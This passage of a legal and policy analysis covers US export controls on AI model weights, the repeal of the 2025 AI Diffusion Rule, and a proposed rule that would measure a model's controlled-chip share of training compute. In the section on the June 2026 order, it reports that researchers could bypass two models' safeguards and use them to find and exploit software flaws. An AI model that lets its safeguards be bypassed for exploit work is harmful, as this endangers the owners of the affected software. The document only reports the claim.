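| Is that equipment subject to the EAR? | Yes, through 734.9(h) | Continue |
| Where are the weights going? | Chile | The weights are subject to the EAR |
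| Does a licence exception apply? | No, the buyer is a Chilean company in Chile | The seller needs a licence, and BIS would presume denial |

The result would change if the buyer were the Chilean branch of a Japanese bank. A licence exception allowed transfers to companies headquartered in the partner countries, including to their sites in other countries, as long as the site met BIS's security requirements and was not in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The Brazilian company could also keep the weights in São Paulo and give the Chilean bank hosted access, since the rule placed no new restrictions on that.

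Suppose the Chilean bank gets its licence and fine-tunes the model on older, slower chips that are not on the list. The new version is still covered, and the bank needs another licence to pass it on.

The note is less clear about models that start below the threshold, and the text does not settle how to treat them. If the Brazilian company used 8×10^25 operations on H100s and then 3×10^25 on unlisted chips, the total would pass 10^26 only during the second run. BIS could argue that the H100s helped produce the final weights. The company could reply that the weights were not a controlled item when they left the H100s, and that the preamble dealt only with further training of weights already under 4E091.

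The opposite case may trouble developers more. A model trained entirely on unlisted chips could become subject to the EAR after a short fine-tuning run on listed ones, because those chips would have produced the new version. A literal reading of the rule supports this result, though it is hard to believe BIS intended it.

### Data centres with mixed chips

The rule refers to a "complete plant", but a data centre has no control-list classification of its own, so in practice BIS would have relied on the phrase "major component". BIS defines a major component as equipment that is "essential" to the production of an item, including testing equipment. The definition gives no minimum number, value or percentage.

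Suppose a developer trains a model in one run on all 20,000 chips in a data centre, and 1,000 of those chips are on the list and subject to the EAR. If the chips are equally fast, the developer could have trained the same model without the listed ones in about 5% more time. The developer could argue that, on an ordinary reading of "essential", the listed chips were not a major component.

That argument becomes harder to apply as the share rises. If listed chips did half the work, the run would take twice as long without them, which is inconvenient but possible. If they did 90% of it, the run would take ten times as long, and the developer would probably never have started. The definition does not specify where in that range the chips become essential.

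BIS would probably have treated the use of any listed chip in the run as enough to trigger the rule. It wrote in the preamble that the listed chips and servers "would be considered 'major components'" and were critical to producing such weights. This treats the chips as essential because of their type, however many the developer used. The Bosch penalty supports this reading, since a microcontroller is usually a small and cheap part of a plant. So does the classification of servers, because a server with one listed chip is itself a listed item.

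The plant or component must still have "produced" the weights, so listed chips running an unrelated service nearby should not count. It is less clear whether chips used only to evaluate a model count, because the definition includes testing equipment. A developer that trained on unlisted chips but ran its final safety tests on a few H100s might be covered.

In 2025, data centres that mixed controlled and uncontrolled chips were mostly a theoretical problem. BIS believed that training above 10^26 operations was impossible without advanced chips and related equipment, and found that many foreign developers were using chips and equipment made with US technology. Mixed data centres become more important as other countries learn to make advanced chips without US tools. A rule that counts any use of controlled chips is simple, but it would treat a model trained with 1% controlled computing the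 same as one trained with 100%.

### Why BIS left out published weights

BIS said it exempted published weights because it knew of no published model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it judged the best published models to be less powerful than the best private ones. It also thought that, for the time being, the benefits of published models outweighed their risks. For example, small companies had built translation tools on them, and independent researchers used them to study safety and defences against cyberattacks. The exemption also covered versions with modest further training, under a 25% allowance.

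BIS also exempted private models that were less capable than the best published one. Anyone looking for a dangerous model could download the published one, so there was little reason to steal a weaker one. The control would have covered fewer models each time someone published a new best model.

Under a taint rule, the exemption would let a developer remove the taint by publishing the weights. A coalition that mainly wanted to stop outsiders from profiting might accept this, because a developer that gives its weights away loses much of the income from selling them. For a coalition worried about what the model can do, the exemption would make the problem worse by rewarding the developer for giving the model to everyone.

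### Withdrawal and repeal

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. The Trump administration dropped it about 48 hours before the deadline, calling its requirements "burdensome", according to Kharon, a sanctions research company. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that Jeffery Kessler, the head of BIS, told officials not to enforce it.

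A year after that announcement, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, found that the rule was still legally in effect. It also found that the refusal to enforce it was a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advised companies to keep checking transactions against the unenforced rule, partly because the government has five years to bring a case.

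Replacing the AI Diffusion Rule took some time. In March 2026 the Commerce Department withdrew a draft that would have required US approval for AI chip exports worldwide, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026 and formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that ECCN 4E091 no longer exists. Since 734.9(l) applied only to weights in that category, it no longer covers anything.

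The November rule keeps the worldwide direct product rule for chips and adds a control on data centres. An exporter now needs a licence to supply advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, roughly the capacity of 760 H100s. The control applies to the chips and the data centre, and a model produced there has no special status. BIS is again controlling the input, but now uses a numerical threshold instead of the word "essential".

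### Huawei's chips and the models trained on them

When BIS announced the withdrawal in May 2025, it also warned companies about advanced Chinese chips, including certain Huawei Ascend models. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*, BIS said using them "risks violating" US export controls and could lead to fines, imprisonment or the loss of export privileges.

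The warning relied on General Prohibition 10, which forbids people from using, buying, selling or servicing an item subject to the EAR if they know someone has broken the rules in connection with it. The reasoning again starts with a direct product rule, under which making or transferring Huawei's chips without a licence may have been a violation if the chips depended on US technology or tools. A company that knowingly uses those chips may then commit another violation.

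A developer that trains a model on Ascend chips is clearly at risk, because training is a use of the chips. But General Prohibition 10 applies to items that are subject to the EAR, and foreign-made weights do not become subject to the EAR merely because a violation occurred during their production. If a Malaysian company that has never used an Ascend chip downloads a Chinese model trained on Ascend chips and runs it on Nvidia chips that it holds lawfully, the warning gives BIS no obvious basis for a case against it.

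The answer might have been different while 734.9(l) was in effect. An Ascend chip that met the performance limits and depended on US technology could have satisfied the plant condition, bringing large, unpublished models trained on it under US law. With that rule gone, the warning applies to the developer but probably not to the model or its later buyers. It also applies to a company that runs any model on Ascend chips, even a model trained elsewhere on legal chips. A taint rule would work in nearly the opposite way, because it would still apply to the weights after they left the chips.

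### The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models

The US government has also restricted models regardless of how they were trained. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence for any export of its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the requirement covered access by any foreign person, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. A US company had reportedly told officials that researchers could bypass the models' safeguards and use them to find and exploit unknown software flaws. Anthropic said it could not block only foreign users at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone.

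The department exempted certain "trusted partners" from the Mythos 5 requirement on 26 June. On 30 June it lifted the requirement for both models, in a letter quoted by Cybersecurity News (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026) gives the same date.

According to Mayer Brown, the order was new in two respects. It appeared to treat a whole model, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It also treated hosted access as an export, although BIS had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export if the user received no code or technology. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests its sponsors thought BIS lacked it. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued, arguing that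 the order exceeded the department's authority.

The department has used such letters fairly regularly for exports of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security. S&P Global reported that Kessler told a House committee this one had not gone through an interagency review and did not need to. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) describes the November rule on data centres as narrowing the older view of remote access without entirely overturning it.

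The order is weak evidence for a taint rule, because it concerned what two named American models could do, and the department did not need to know which chips had trained them. But the order shows that officials who want to control a model may try to restrict hosted access as well as the weights. Under the January 2025 rule, the hypothetical Brazilian company could have avoided the licence requirement by keeping its weights in Brazil and selling access.

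### Objections to the rule

The Brazilian case shows why foreign governments might resent a direct product rule. A Brazilian company that had trained its model in Brazil, on chips it owned lawfully, would have needed permission from Washington to sell it in Chile, or even to another Brazilian company. BIS argued that the risk was the same wherever developers produced the weights, and that being subject to US law did not always mean needing a licence. The second point would have done little to reassure Brazilian companies, because BIS applied a presumption of denial to their licence applications.

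An import ban avoids much of this problem. When the EU bans fuel made from Russian crude, it regulates its own importers and leaves an Indian refinery free to sell to anyone else. States in a coalition could likewise ban imports of tainted models. They could also agree by treaty to restrict their own developers' exports, though non-members would still object if the coalition claimed authority over sales between two of them.

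The rule also divided US allies. BIS chose partner countries that had measures against diversion and whose companies it expected to use AI in ways that served shared interests. Only 10 of the EU's 27 members were chosen, and Poland was not one of them. According to Morrison Foerster, both allies and industry protested. *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (Nextgov, 2025) reports Nvidia's claim that the rule would manipulate markets and undermine US leadership. In a statement quoted by Kharon, BIS later criticised the rule for downgrading countries to "second-tier status". Yet its November 2026 rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for US-headquartered companies.

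Enforcement would have been even harder. BIS acknowledged that it would be difficult to stop weights from spreading after a single leak, so it concentrated on the chips. It also warned cloud companies that training a covered model for a customer headquartered outside the partner countries was a "red flag", and told them to ask whether the customer planned to export the model.

That approach works only if BIS knows where the chips are, and its record is not encouraging. In May 2026 it had to remind companies that selling advanced chips to Chinese subsidiaries outside China required a licence. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that wants stronger controls, took the reminder as a sign that American companies had already made such sales. Even in the Bosch case, which involved physical sensors as well as software, the company reported itself. A foreign developer with a file of weights and no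 US business to protect would have much less reason to do so.

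## Measuring controlled content as a share of training compute

Lawmakers could restrict a model based on the share of its training compute that came from controlled chips, rather than for any use of them. Trade agreements similarly measure how much of a product's value comes from member countries. Lawmakers would first have to decide which computing to count, and existing AI laws and proposals differ on that.

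### Content shares in trade agreements

The USMCA, the US-Mexico-Canada trade agreement, has two formulas for its content share, which it calls "regional value content":

- **Transaction value:** (price − non-originating materials) ÷ price × 100
- **Net cost:** (net cost − non-originating materials) ÷ net cost × 100

Non-originating materials are inputs that fail the agreement's origin rules, plus any whose origin the producer cannot establish. Regulations published by USTR exclude international shipping costs, such as transport, handling and insurance, from the price. Net cost is roughly the producer's total cost minus marketing, royalties, shipping and a few other items. Canada's version, published by Justice Canada, lets the business choose between the price and net cost methods, with exceptions.

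Suppose a pump sells for $100, has a net cost of $70, and contains $38 of non-originating materials. Its regional value content is 62% by transaction value but only 46% by net cost. Many USMCA product rules require 60% under the first method or 50% under the second, so the producer would choose the first. The results differ because the transaction value method counts the $30 difference between price and net cost, which includes the producer's profit, as North American content.

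### Why money is a poor measure for weights

The transaction value method requires a price, but developers seldom sell weights. Most either sell hosted access or publish the weights for free, and a price of zero would make the formula divide by zero. A company that sends weights to its own foreign subsidiary can set almost any price. Customs officials have the same problem with goods and often look for similar sales between unrelated companies, but unrelated companies rarely sell weights to each other.

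Copying models makes the problem worse. A pump factory can spread the cost of its machines over the number of pumps it expects to make, but a developer that spends $100 million on training can make one copy or a million for almost the same total cost. The cost per copy therefore depends on how many customers the developer eventually finds.

Using the total cost of training would avoid that problem, but export controls themselves distort the price of computing. Suppose a developer pays $2 an hour for unrestricted chips and $6 an hour for equally fast smuggled ones, and uses both for the same number of hours. The smuggled chips do 50% of the computation but make up 75% of the computing cost. If a government gave the developer the smuggled chips for free, their share of the cost would fall to zero.

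California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, used a standard price for computing rather than what the developer paid. According to a California State Assembly analysis, its main test covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million, based on the average market price of cloud computing when training started. A standard price removes the effect of subsidies and smuggling premiums. But it also makes the cost little more than the amount of computing multiplied by a fixed price, so a taint rule might as well use the amount of computing directly.

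Wages and data costs can also distort the controlled share. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) point out in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that data written by people is expensive but uses no computing, while data generated by machines is cheap but uses a lot. If a rule included data costs, a developer could lower its controlled share by hiring more writers. Casper and colleagues still recommend separate cost and compute thresholds, partly because a developer that buys answers from another company's model knows what it paid but may not know how much computing they took. Under a taint rule, officials could use invoices to help estimate computing that they cannot measure.

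### Defining the compute share

The compute share is the training compute done on controlled chips divided by all the training compute that the rule counts:

Compute share = controlled training compute ÷ total counted training compute

No existing law uses this fraction, though two rules compare amounts of training compute. The EU compares the computing used to modify a model with that used to train the original, as described earlier. Under the January 2025 US rule, according to National Law Review, a model derived from published weights lost its exemption if the additional training exceeded the higher of 2.5×10^25 operations and 25% of the operations used to train the most advanced published model. Both ratios compare stages of training, regardless of the chips used.

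Counting rules also affect a share differently from a fixed threshold. If a law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting more activities can only bring more models under it. But counting more work done on unrestricted chips lowers a model's controlled share, and a developer could run unnecessary jobs on those chips to lower it further. Counting rules written to stop developers from under-reporting their computing could therefore make a share-based rule easier to evade.

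### What existing texts count

The European Commission (2025) set out rules for counting training compute in an annex to its July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", which brings extra safety duties. To check whether a model meets this threshold, the developer should generally count all computing that contributed to the model's capabilities. For smaller models, the developer counts only computing that directly contributed to updating the weights.

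California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, has a much shorter rule for counting training compute. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) includes compute from the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications". It counts both integer and floating-point operations, the two main kinds of arithmetic that chips perform.

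Two research papers take nearly opposite approaches to counting compute. Casper and colleagues would count all the compute a developer uses to develop the final system, with a few exemptions. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) would count compute only if it directly updates the final weights or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state.

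| Activity | European Commission | SB 53 | Casper and colleagues | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First training run and post-training | Count | Count | Count | Count |
| Failed runs and experiments | Exclude if they only taught the researchers something | Not mentioned | Count | Exclude |
| Synthetic data | Count unless public | Not mentioned | Count unless from an existing open source | Exclude if reusable |
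| Text generated during reinforcement learning | Count, under the general rule | Probably count | Count | Count |
| Training a teacher model | Exclude | Not mentioned | Count | Usually exclude |
| Safety testing | Exclude | Not mentioned | Exclude if it only reduces risk | Exclude |

The EU rules on counting compute do not appear to have changed in 2026. The July amendments to the AI Act described in Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) mostly concern deadlines, high-risk systems and a ban on "nudifier" apps, and none affects compute counting. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments wanted the 10^25 threshold updated but the Commission had not committed to doing so. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definition of a frontier model by 1 January 2027.

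### What a taint rule should count

The compute used for the final training run and all post-training clearly belongs in the calculation. All of it counts toward the denominator, and any portion run on controlled chips also counts toward the numerator. Deciding whether to count the other activities is harder.

Casper and colleagues want to count abandoned branches of a project because developers could otherwise leave out large parts of their work. That makes sense for a compute threshold, but in a rule based on shares it would let a developer lower the controlled share by running pointless experiments on unrestricted chips. Experiments are also hard to assign to a single model, since one result may influence everything a company trains for years. A taint rule should therefore exclude failed runs and experiments from both the numerator and the denominator. If a developer abandons a run and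 later resumes it from a saved copy of the weights, however, the compute used up to that copy should count, because the final model was built on it.

During reinforcement learning, a model generates many answers for a scoring system to rate before each update to its weights, and generating them can take more computing than the update. Erben and colleagues give the extreme example of AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned by playing against itself. Choosing each move took about 5.4×10^13 operations, while training on that move took about 10^11. A rule that counted only the updates would have left out more than 99% of the computing.

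The difference is usually smaller for language models, but it can still be large. Generating a token, which is a word or part of a word, takes about two operations for each of the model's parameters, and training on a token takes about six. In a hypothetical run where the model generates 12 tokens for every one it trains on, generation would take 80% of the computing. Generation should count toward the share, because developers could otherwise do all of it on controlled chips, train on other chips, and report a share of zero.

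Synthetic data is training data that a model generates, often before the main training run. The European Commission counts the compute used to generate private synthetic data toward training compute, including compute for data the developer discards. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute for all 100. Public synthetic data is exempt because developers may be unable to distinguish it from other public data.

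Erben and colleagues recommend excluding reusable synthetic data even if it is private. They argue that a company making its own data should not be treated differently from one buying the same data, and that auditors would struggle to identify which model generated it. But they acknowledge that the exclusion conflicts with the AI Act's explanatory text, which lists synthetic data generation as part of training compute.

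The Commission's approach suits a taint rule better, since generating data on controlled chips is an easy way to benefit from them without using them for the training run. But it needs two changes. Casper and colleagues note that a developer could avoid counting its own material by publishing it first, and suggest counting anything it released within, for example, six months before development began. The rule should also count discarded samples only if controlled chips generated them. Otherwise, a developer could lower its controlled share by generating huge amounts of unused text on unrestricted chips.

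In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Casper and colleagues consider this the most important loophole in compute accounting. They say DeepSeek-V3's widely quoted $6 million budget left out the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model that DeepSeek used as a teacher. According to their paper, the Commission's draft guidelines counted the compute used to train teacher models. The final version exempts that compute, but the compute used to generate the teacher's private outputs would still count as part of producing synthetic data.

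The student's share should include the compute used to generate the teacher's outputs, and the rules for content inherited from earlier models should cover the teacher's own training. Excluding that training entirely would let a developer train a powerful teacher on controlled chips and then use it to make a student that appears to have no controlled content. Counting all of it toward each student would be excessive if the same teacher has 50 students and millions of paying users, and Erben and colleagues find no reliable way to work out how much belongs to each student.

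Safety tests on listed chips might have been enough to trigger the January 2025 US rule. The European Commission's approach would not count them, because they don't improve the model, and it would be sensible for a taint rule to leave them out too. Safety training, however, changes the weights. Casper and colleagues would exempt it if it does not also make the model more capable, but Erben and colleagues warn that safety and capability effects are often hard to separate. Counting all training is simpler, as long as safety training uses little compute.

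### A worked example

Suppose a hypothetical developer pretrains a model on unrestricted chips using 4×10^25 operations. It then does reinforcement learning on controlled chips using 1×10^25 operations, including text generation. It has also used controlled chips to generate private synthetic data, which took 2×10^25 operations. The share depends heavily on what the rule counts:

| Hypothetical case | Controlled compute | Total compute | Compute share |
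|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data excluded | 1×10^25 | 5×10^25 | 20% |
| Synthetic data included | 3×10^25 | 7×10^25 | 43% |
| Synthetic data included, but generated on unrestricted chips | 1×10^25 | 7×10^25 | 14% |
| Synthetic data included, plus 5×10^25 of failed runs on unrestricted chips | 3×10^25 | 12×10^25 | 25% |
| Synthetic data included, plus a teacher trained with 9×10^25 on controlled chips | 12×10^25 | 16×10^25 | 75% |

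The approach Erben and colleagues recommend would give 20%, assuming the synthetic data is reusable. The most natural reading of SB 53 would also give 20%, while the European Commission's method would give 43%. If the developer published the data, the Commission's exemption would reduce the share to 20%, even though the chips and the model would be the same.

In the fourth case, counting the failed runs dilutes the share from 43% to 25%, even though they contribute nothing to the model. In the fifth case, the teacher's training accounts for most of the compute, so how distillation is counted could matter more than all the other counting rules combined.

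### Hours are not operations

Chip-hours are easier to record than operations, but they misstate shares of compute when chips run at different speeds. Suppose a developer uses 1,000 fast chips and 1,000 slow ones for 1,000 hours each. Each fast chip does 4×10^14 useful operations a second, and each slow chip does 2×10^14. Each group accounts for 50% of the chip-hours, but the fast chips do 1.44×10^24 operations (67% of the total) and the slow ones do 0.72×10^24 (33%). A rule based on hours would therefore understate the controlled share if the fast chips are the controlled ones, and overstate it if the slow chips are.

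The European Commission allows developers to calculate operations from their hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here C is the training compute, N is the number of chips, L is the time in seconds, H is each chip's maximum speed in operations per second, and U is utilisation, the fraction of that speed the chips achieve. In one of the Commission's examples, a developer trained an image model for 200,000 chip-hours on Nvidia A100s. At a maximum speed of 3×10^14 operations per second and 50% utilisation, the training took about 10^23 operations.

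For data centres with several types of chip, the Commission's formula uses an average maximum speed. This average is enough to calculate total compute, but not the share from controlled chips. To find that share, developers would have to calculate compute separately for controlled and unrestricted chips, using each group's own utilisation.

Utilisation can change the result considerably. Erben and colleagues report that it is usually between 20% and 60% when developers train language models. Suppose controlled and unrestricted chips have the same maximum speed and run for the same time, but the controlled chips achieve 60% of that speed and the unrestricted chips achieve 20%. The controlled chips then do 75% of the work, whereas a calculation based on maximum speeds would put their share at 50%.

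When fast and slow chips work together on one run, their utilisation can differ. If the two groups in the first example each get the same amount of data and must finish every step together, the fast chips spend half their time waiting, and each group does 50% of the operations. A calculation that assumed equal utilisation would put the fast chips' share at 67%.

### Number precision

Training at lower precision, with 8 bits per number instead of 16, typically doubles the number of operations a chip can do each second. The European Commission's method counts all operations equally, regardless of precision. Erben and colleagues support this because models trained with the same number of operations at different precisions differ only slightly in capability.

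US chip controls instead use "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that is twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16 therefore gets the same score for both. This is a reasonable way to compare chips, but it would distort the controlled share of a model's training. If controlled chips do 10^25 operations at 8 bits and unrestricted chips do 10^25 at 16 bits, the controlled share is 50% when all operations count equally, but 33% when they are weighted by bits. The 50% figure is better because the two halves of the training contribute about equally to the model.

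Developers must still use the chip's maximum speed for the precision they trained at. If they trained at 16 bits but used the chip's 8-bit speed in the formula, they would report about twice the true amount of compute. A developer could lower its reported share of controlled content by doing this only for its unrestricted chips.

### Estimating compute from the model

The alternative to hardware records is a formula based on the model and its data:

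Training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Training takes about six operations per token for each active parameter, meaning each parameter the model uses to process that token. About two of the six are for processing the token, and about four are for working out how the weights should change. For a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, the European Commission calculates about 7.5×10^22 operations.

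Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters at a time. DeepSeek-V3, for example, uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3.3×10^24 operations using only the active parameters. Counting all the parameters gives 6×10^25, which is around 18 times too many.

The estimate is fairly accurate for ordinary training. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues compare a result of 3.8×10^25 operations with 4.06×10^25 from a more detailed calculation, a difference of about 6%. The estimate needs adjusting for generated text, which takes two operations per parameter per token instead of six. It also gives only a total, so if a developer trained a model on both controlled and unrestricted chips, officials would need hardware records to divide the operations between them.

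Erben and colleagues compared the two methods for 23 models and found that their estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. In the hypothetical model above, with synthetic data excluded, using different methods for the two stages could turn a 20% share into anything from 15% to 26%. But if one method overestimates or underestimates both stages by the same proportion, the errors cancel out. A taint rule should therefore require developers to use one method throughout where possible.

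The European Commission accepts estimates of total training compute within a 30% margin of error. If a taint rule allowed that margin separately for each stage, a 20% share could be reported as anything from 12% to 32%. Erben and colleagues would let developers skip detailed tracking of activities that together use less than 20% of total compute. This may be fine for a threshold that separates models by factors of ten, but under a taint rule a developer could put all its controlled computing into the untracked part.

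### When a chip counts as controlled

A government may restrict a chip after a developer has legally bought it. The United States has expanded its controls several times, and King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* lists rules in October 2022, October 2023, October 2024, December 2024 and January 2025. Nvidia designed its H800 chip for China to stay within the 2022 limits, but the 2023 rule restricted it too. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. If DeepSeek bought them before the 2023 rule took effect, the purchase could have been lawful even though the training happened later.

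A compute share needs a date for determining each chip's status. Suppose a hypothetical company buys all its chips in January, starts a six-month training run in June, and sells the model the following year. A new control takes effect halfway through the run. If the chips do the same amount of work every month, the model's compute share depends entirely on the date the rule uses:

| Date used | Compute share of the hypothetical model |
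|---|---|
| When the developer bought the chips | 0% |
| When the chips did the training | 50% |
| When the developer sold the model | 100% |

Using the purchase date is fairest to companies that followed the law when they bought their chips. But a developer with a large stockpile could keep training models with no controlled content for years after a control took effect, and officials would need reliable purchase records for every chip. The sale date is easiest for customs officials, who could check the current list of controlled chips. But it would let a government increase a finished model's controlled content by adding a chip to the list after the developer could no longer avoid using it. WTO rules prohibit retroactive changes to ordinary rules of origin for much the same reason.

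The date of training is the best compromise, because developers then know that further use of a newly controlled chip has consequences. Regulating use as well as purchase has some precedent. In its guidance, BIS warns Americans against providing support or services without prior authorization if they know the work will help train AI models for companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo.

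Developers would still need a transition period for runs already in progress. Erben and colleagues estimate that training runs typically last two to six months and recommend that regulators not change the rules during a run. California's SB 53 directs officials reviewing its definitions to consider whether developers can know before training starts that the law will apply to them. A taint rule could treat a newly controlled chip as unrestricted for, say, six months if the developer had registered the run before the government announced the control. Without the registration requirement, developers could claim that almost any run had already begun.

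Older models need a separate transition rule. The EU gave developers two more years to comply for general-purpose models already on the market before 2 August 2025. The European Commission also said developers need not retrain those models where that is impossible for past actions. An equivalent taint rule would exclude computing done before it took effect but count any later training on controlled chips.

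The rule should also go by a chip's status on the day it was used, even if a government later removes the control. Otherwise, a restricted model could become unrestricted without any change to it, and developers would have a reason to stockpile work done on controlled chips until the rules loosened. States in an agreement would need a shared, dated list of controlled chips, because a chip restricted under American law may be legal in another member state.

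## Thresholds and de minimis allowances: how much controlled compute should count

Once officials can work out a model's compute share, lawmakers have to decide what share makes the model tainted. Trade lawyers call an amount small enough to ignore a de minimis allowance. (Customs officials also use the term for unrelated duty exemptions on low-value parcels.) Allowances in existing law range from zero to a quarter of a product's value, depending largely on what the government wants to prevent.

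### Allowances in trade and export law

US export controls generally apply to a foreign-made product if controlled US content makes up more than 25% of its value. The limit falls to 10% for sales to a few heavily embargoed countries, such as Iran and North Korea, and to zero for certain sensitive items. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* gives the calculation:

US content = value of controlled US content ÷ value of the foreign-made product × 100

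A US part generally counts only if it would need a licence to go to the same destination by itself, so a product's percentage of controlled US content can vary by destination. Suppose a German machine sells for $100,000. It contains an $18,000 US sensor that needs a licence for both China and Vietnam, and a $12,000 US controller that needs one only for China. The machine's controlled US content is 18% for Vietnam and 30% for China, so only a sale to China exceeds the 25% limit.

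Both values must reflect fair market prices, so a company cannot reduce the percentage by buying parts cheaply from a US affiliate. For software, a producer may also count its estimated future sales. If a program contains controlled US code worth $200,000 and has $500,000 in orders, its US content is 40%. Forecasting another $1.5 million in sales reduces that to 10%. Counting future sales partly solves the problem of valuing something a company can copy without limit, but it makes the result depend on the company's own forecast.

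The de minimis formula would not work for training chips. BIS treats US content as incorporated only if the product needs it to function and the seller normally supplies it with the product. Technology and source code used only to design or produce the product do not count. A training chip stays in the data centre, so it would contribute 0% of a model's value. A taint rule could borrow the idea of an allowance but would have to apply it to training compute.

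The 25% allowance lets foreign manufacturers use some US parts without US permission to sell the whole product. Without it, some would avoid US parts. The separate US controls on military items have no such general allowance. In the 2000s, the European manufacturer Thales Alenia Space marketed satellites as free of parts covered by those controls, so that Chinese rockets could launch them, and US parts makers lost business as a result. A taint rule, by contrast, would be intended to persuade developers to avoid the restricted input.

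BIS sets no de minimis allowance where it is most worried about evasion. Unless an exclusion applies, certain foreign-made chipmaking machines lose their allowance if they contain even one listed US chip and are going to China or another country under a US arms embargo. The November 2026 control on data centres has no allowance either. Morrison Foerster calls it a "see-through" provision, because US chips remain covered after a company builds them into a foreign-made product. BIS (2026) said it wanted to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around chip restrictions.

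Trade agreements have allowances for a more practical reason. Without them, one minor foreign part could disqualify a whole product. Suppose a rule requires every foreign input in a Mexican lamp to change tariff heading, and a $200 lamp contains a $12 Chinese part that falls under the same heading as the lamp. The part is 6% of the price, so the lamp keeps its preferential treatment under the USMCA's 10% allowance. A $25 part would be 12.5% of the price, and the lamp would lose that treatment.

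| Law | Usual allowance | What the law ignores |
|---|---|---|
| US export controls, most destinations | 25% of value | Controlled US content |
| US export controls, heavily embargoed destinations | 10% of value | Controlled US content |
| USMCA | 10% of value, or of weight for textiles | Foreign inputs that do not make the required change of heading |
| EU–UK trade agreement | 10% of value, or 15% of weight for most farm products | Foreign inputs that fail the product's rule |
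| Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act | None | Nothing |

Both trade agreements prevent producers from adding this allowance to another one. Under the USMCA, the $12 part still counts as foreign content if the lamp must also meet a regional content requirement. Under the EU–UK agreement, a producer cannot use the general tolerance to exceed the maximum foreign percentage set by the product's own rule. A taint rule needs the same protection. If it allowed 10% controlled compute overall and another 10% for synthetic data, developers would plan to use the full 20%.

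The Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act restricts US imports of goods made "wholly or in part" in China's Xinjiang region, unless the importer can overcome a presumption that they involved forced labour. The Act has no de minimis allowance, so a shirt with 2% Xinjiang cotton is treated the same as one with 100%. Congress wanted to keep out goods made with any forced labour, and an allowance would also have let mills blend in a little banned cotton. But without an allowance, importers must investigate even minor inputs. A similar rule for AI models would be expensive for a developer that rents computing from several companies.

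### Thresholds already written for AI

Under the January 2025 US rule, a model derived from published weights kept its exemption if the additional training used no more than 2.5×10^25 operations or 25% of the operations used to train the most advanced published model, whichever was higher.

The 25% figure would have mattered only after someone published a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, since a quarter of any smaller total is less than 2.5×10^25. Until then, a developer could have trained Meta's Llama 3.1 405B for another 2.5×10^25 operations, about two-thirds of the amount used in its original training, and kept the exemption.

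Even that amount would have had no effect on a model derived from Llama, because the total of about 6.3×10^25 operations would still have been below the rule's 10^26 threshold. As long as the best published model was below 10^26, the allowance could affect only models originally trained with at least 7.5×10^25 operations.

Under the EU's one-third guideline, a company that modifies a model using more than a third of the original training compute generally becomes its provider and takes on duties under the AI Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes this as a high threshold that most fine-tuning will not reach. The duties cover only the modification, so the company does not have to document the original developer's work.

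The Commission chose a relative threshold because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. Fine-tuning on 10 billion tokens takes about 4×10^20 operations for a model with 7 billion active parameters, but about 4×10^22 for one with 700 billion. An absolute limit could therefore treat two companies differently even if they used the same data for the same purpose.

A modifier may not know how much computing the original model took. If it also cannot estimate the figure, the guidelines substitute a third of a legal threshold:

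| Original model | Fallback threshold for the modification |
|---|---|
| General-purpose model with systemic risk | A third of 10^25, or about 3.3×10^24 operations |
| Other general-purpose model | A third of 10^23, or about 3.3×10^22 operations |

The fallback can be much stricter than the ordinary test. If a systemic-risk model took 6×10^25 operations to train, a third would be 2×10^25, six times the fallback. This gives a modifier a reason to find the real figure or estimate it well. A taint rule could use the same incentive, though applying it would also require knowing which chips were used.

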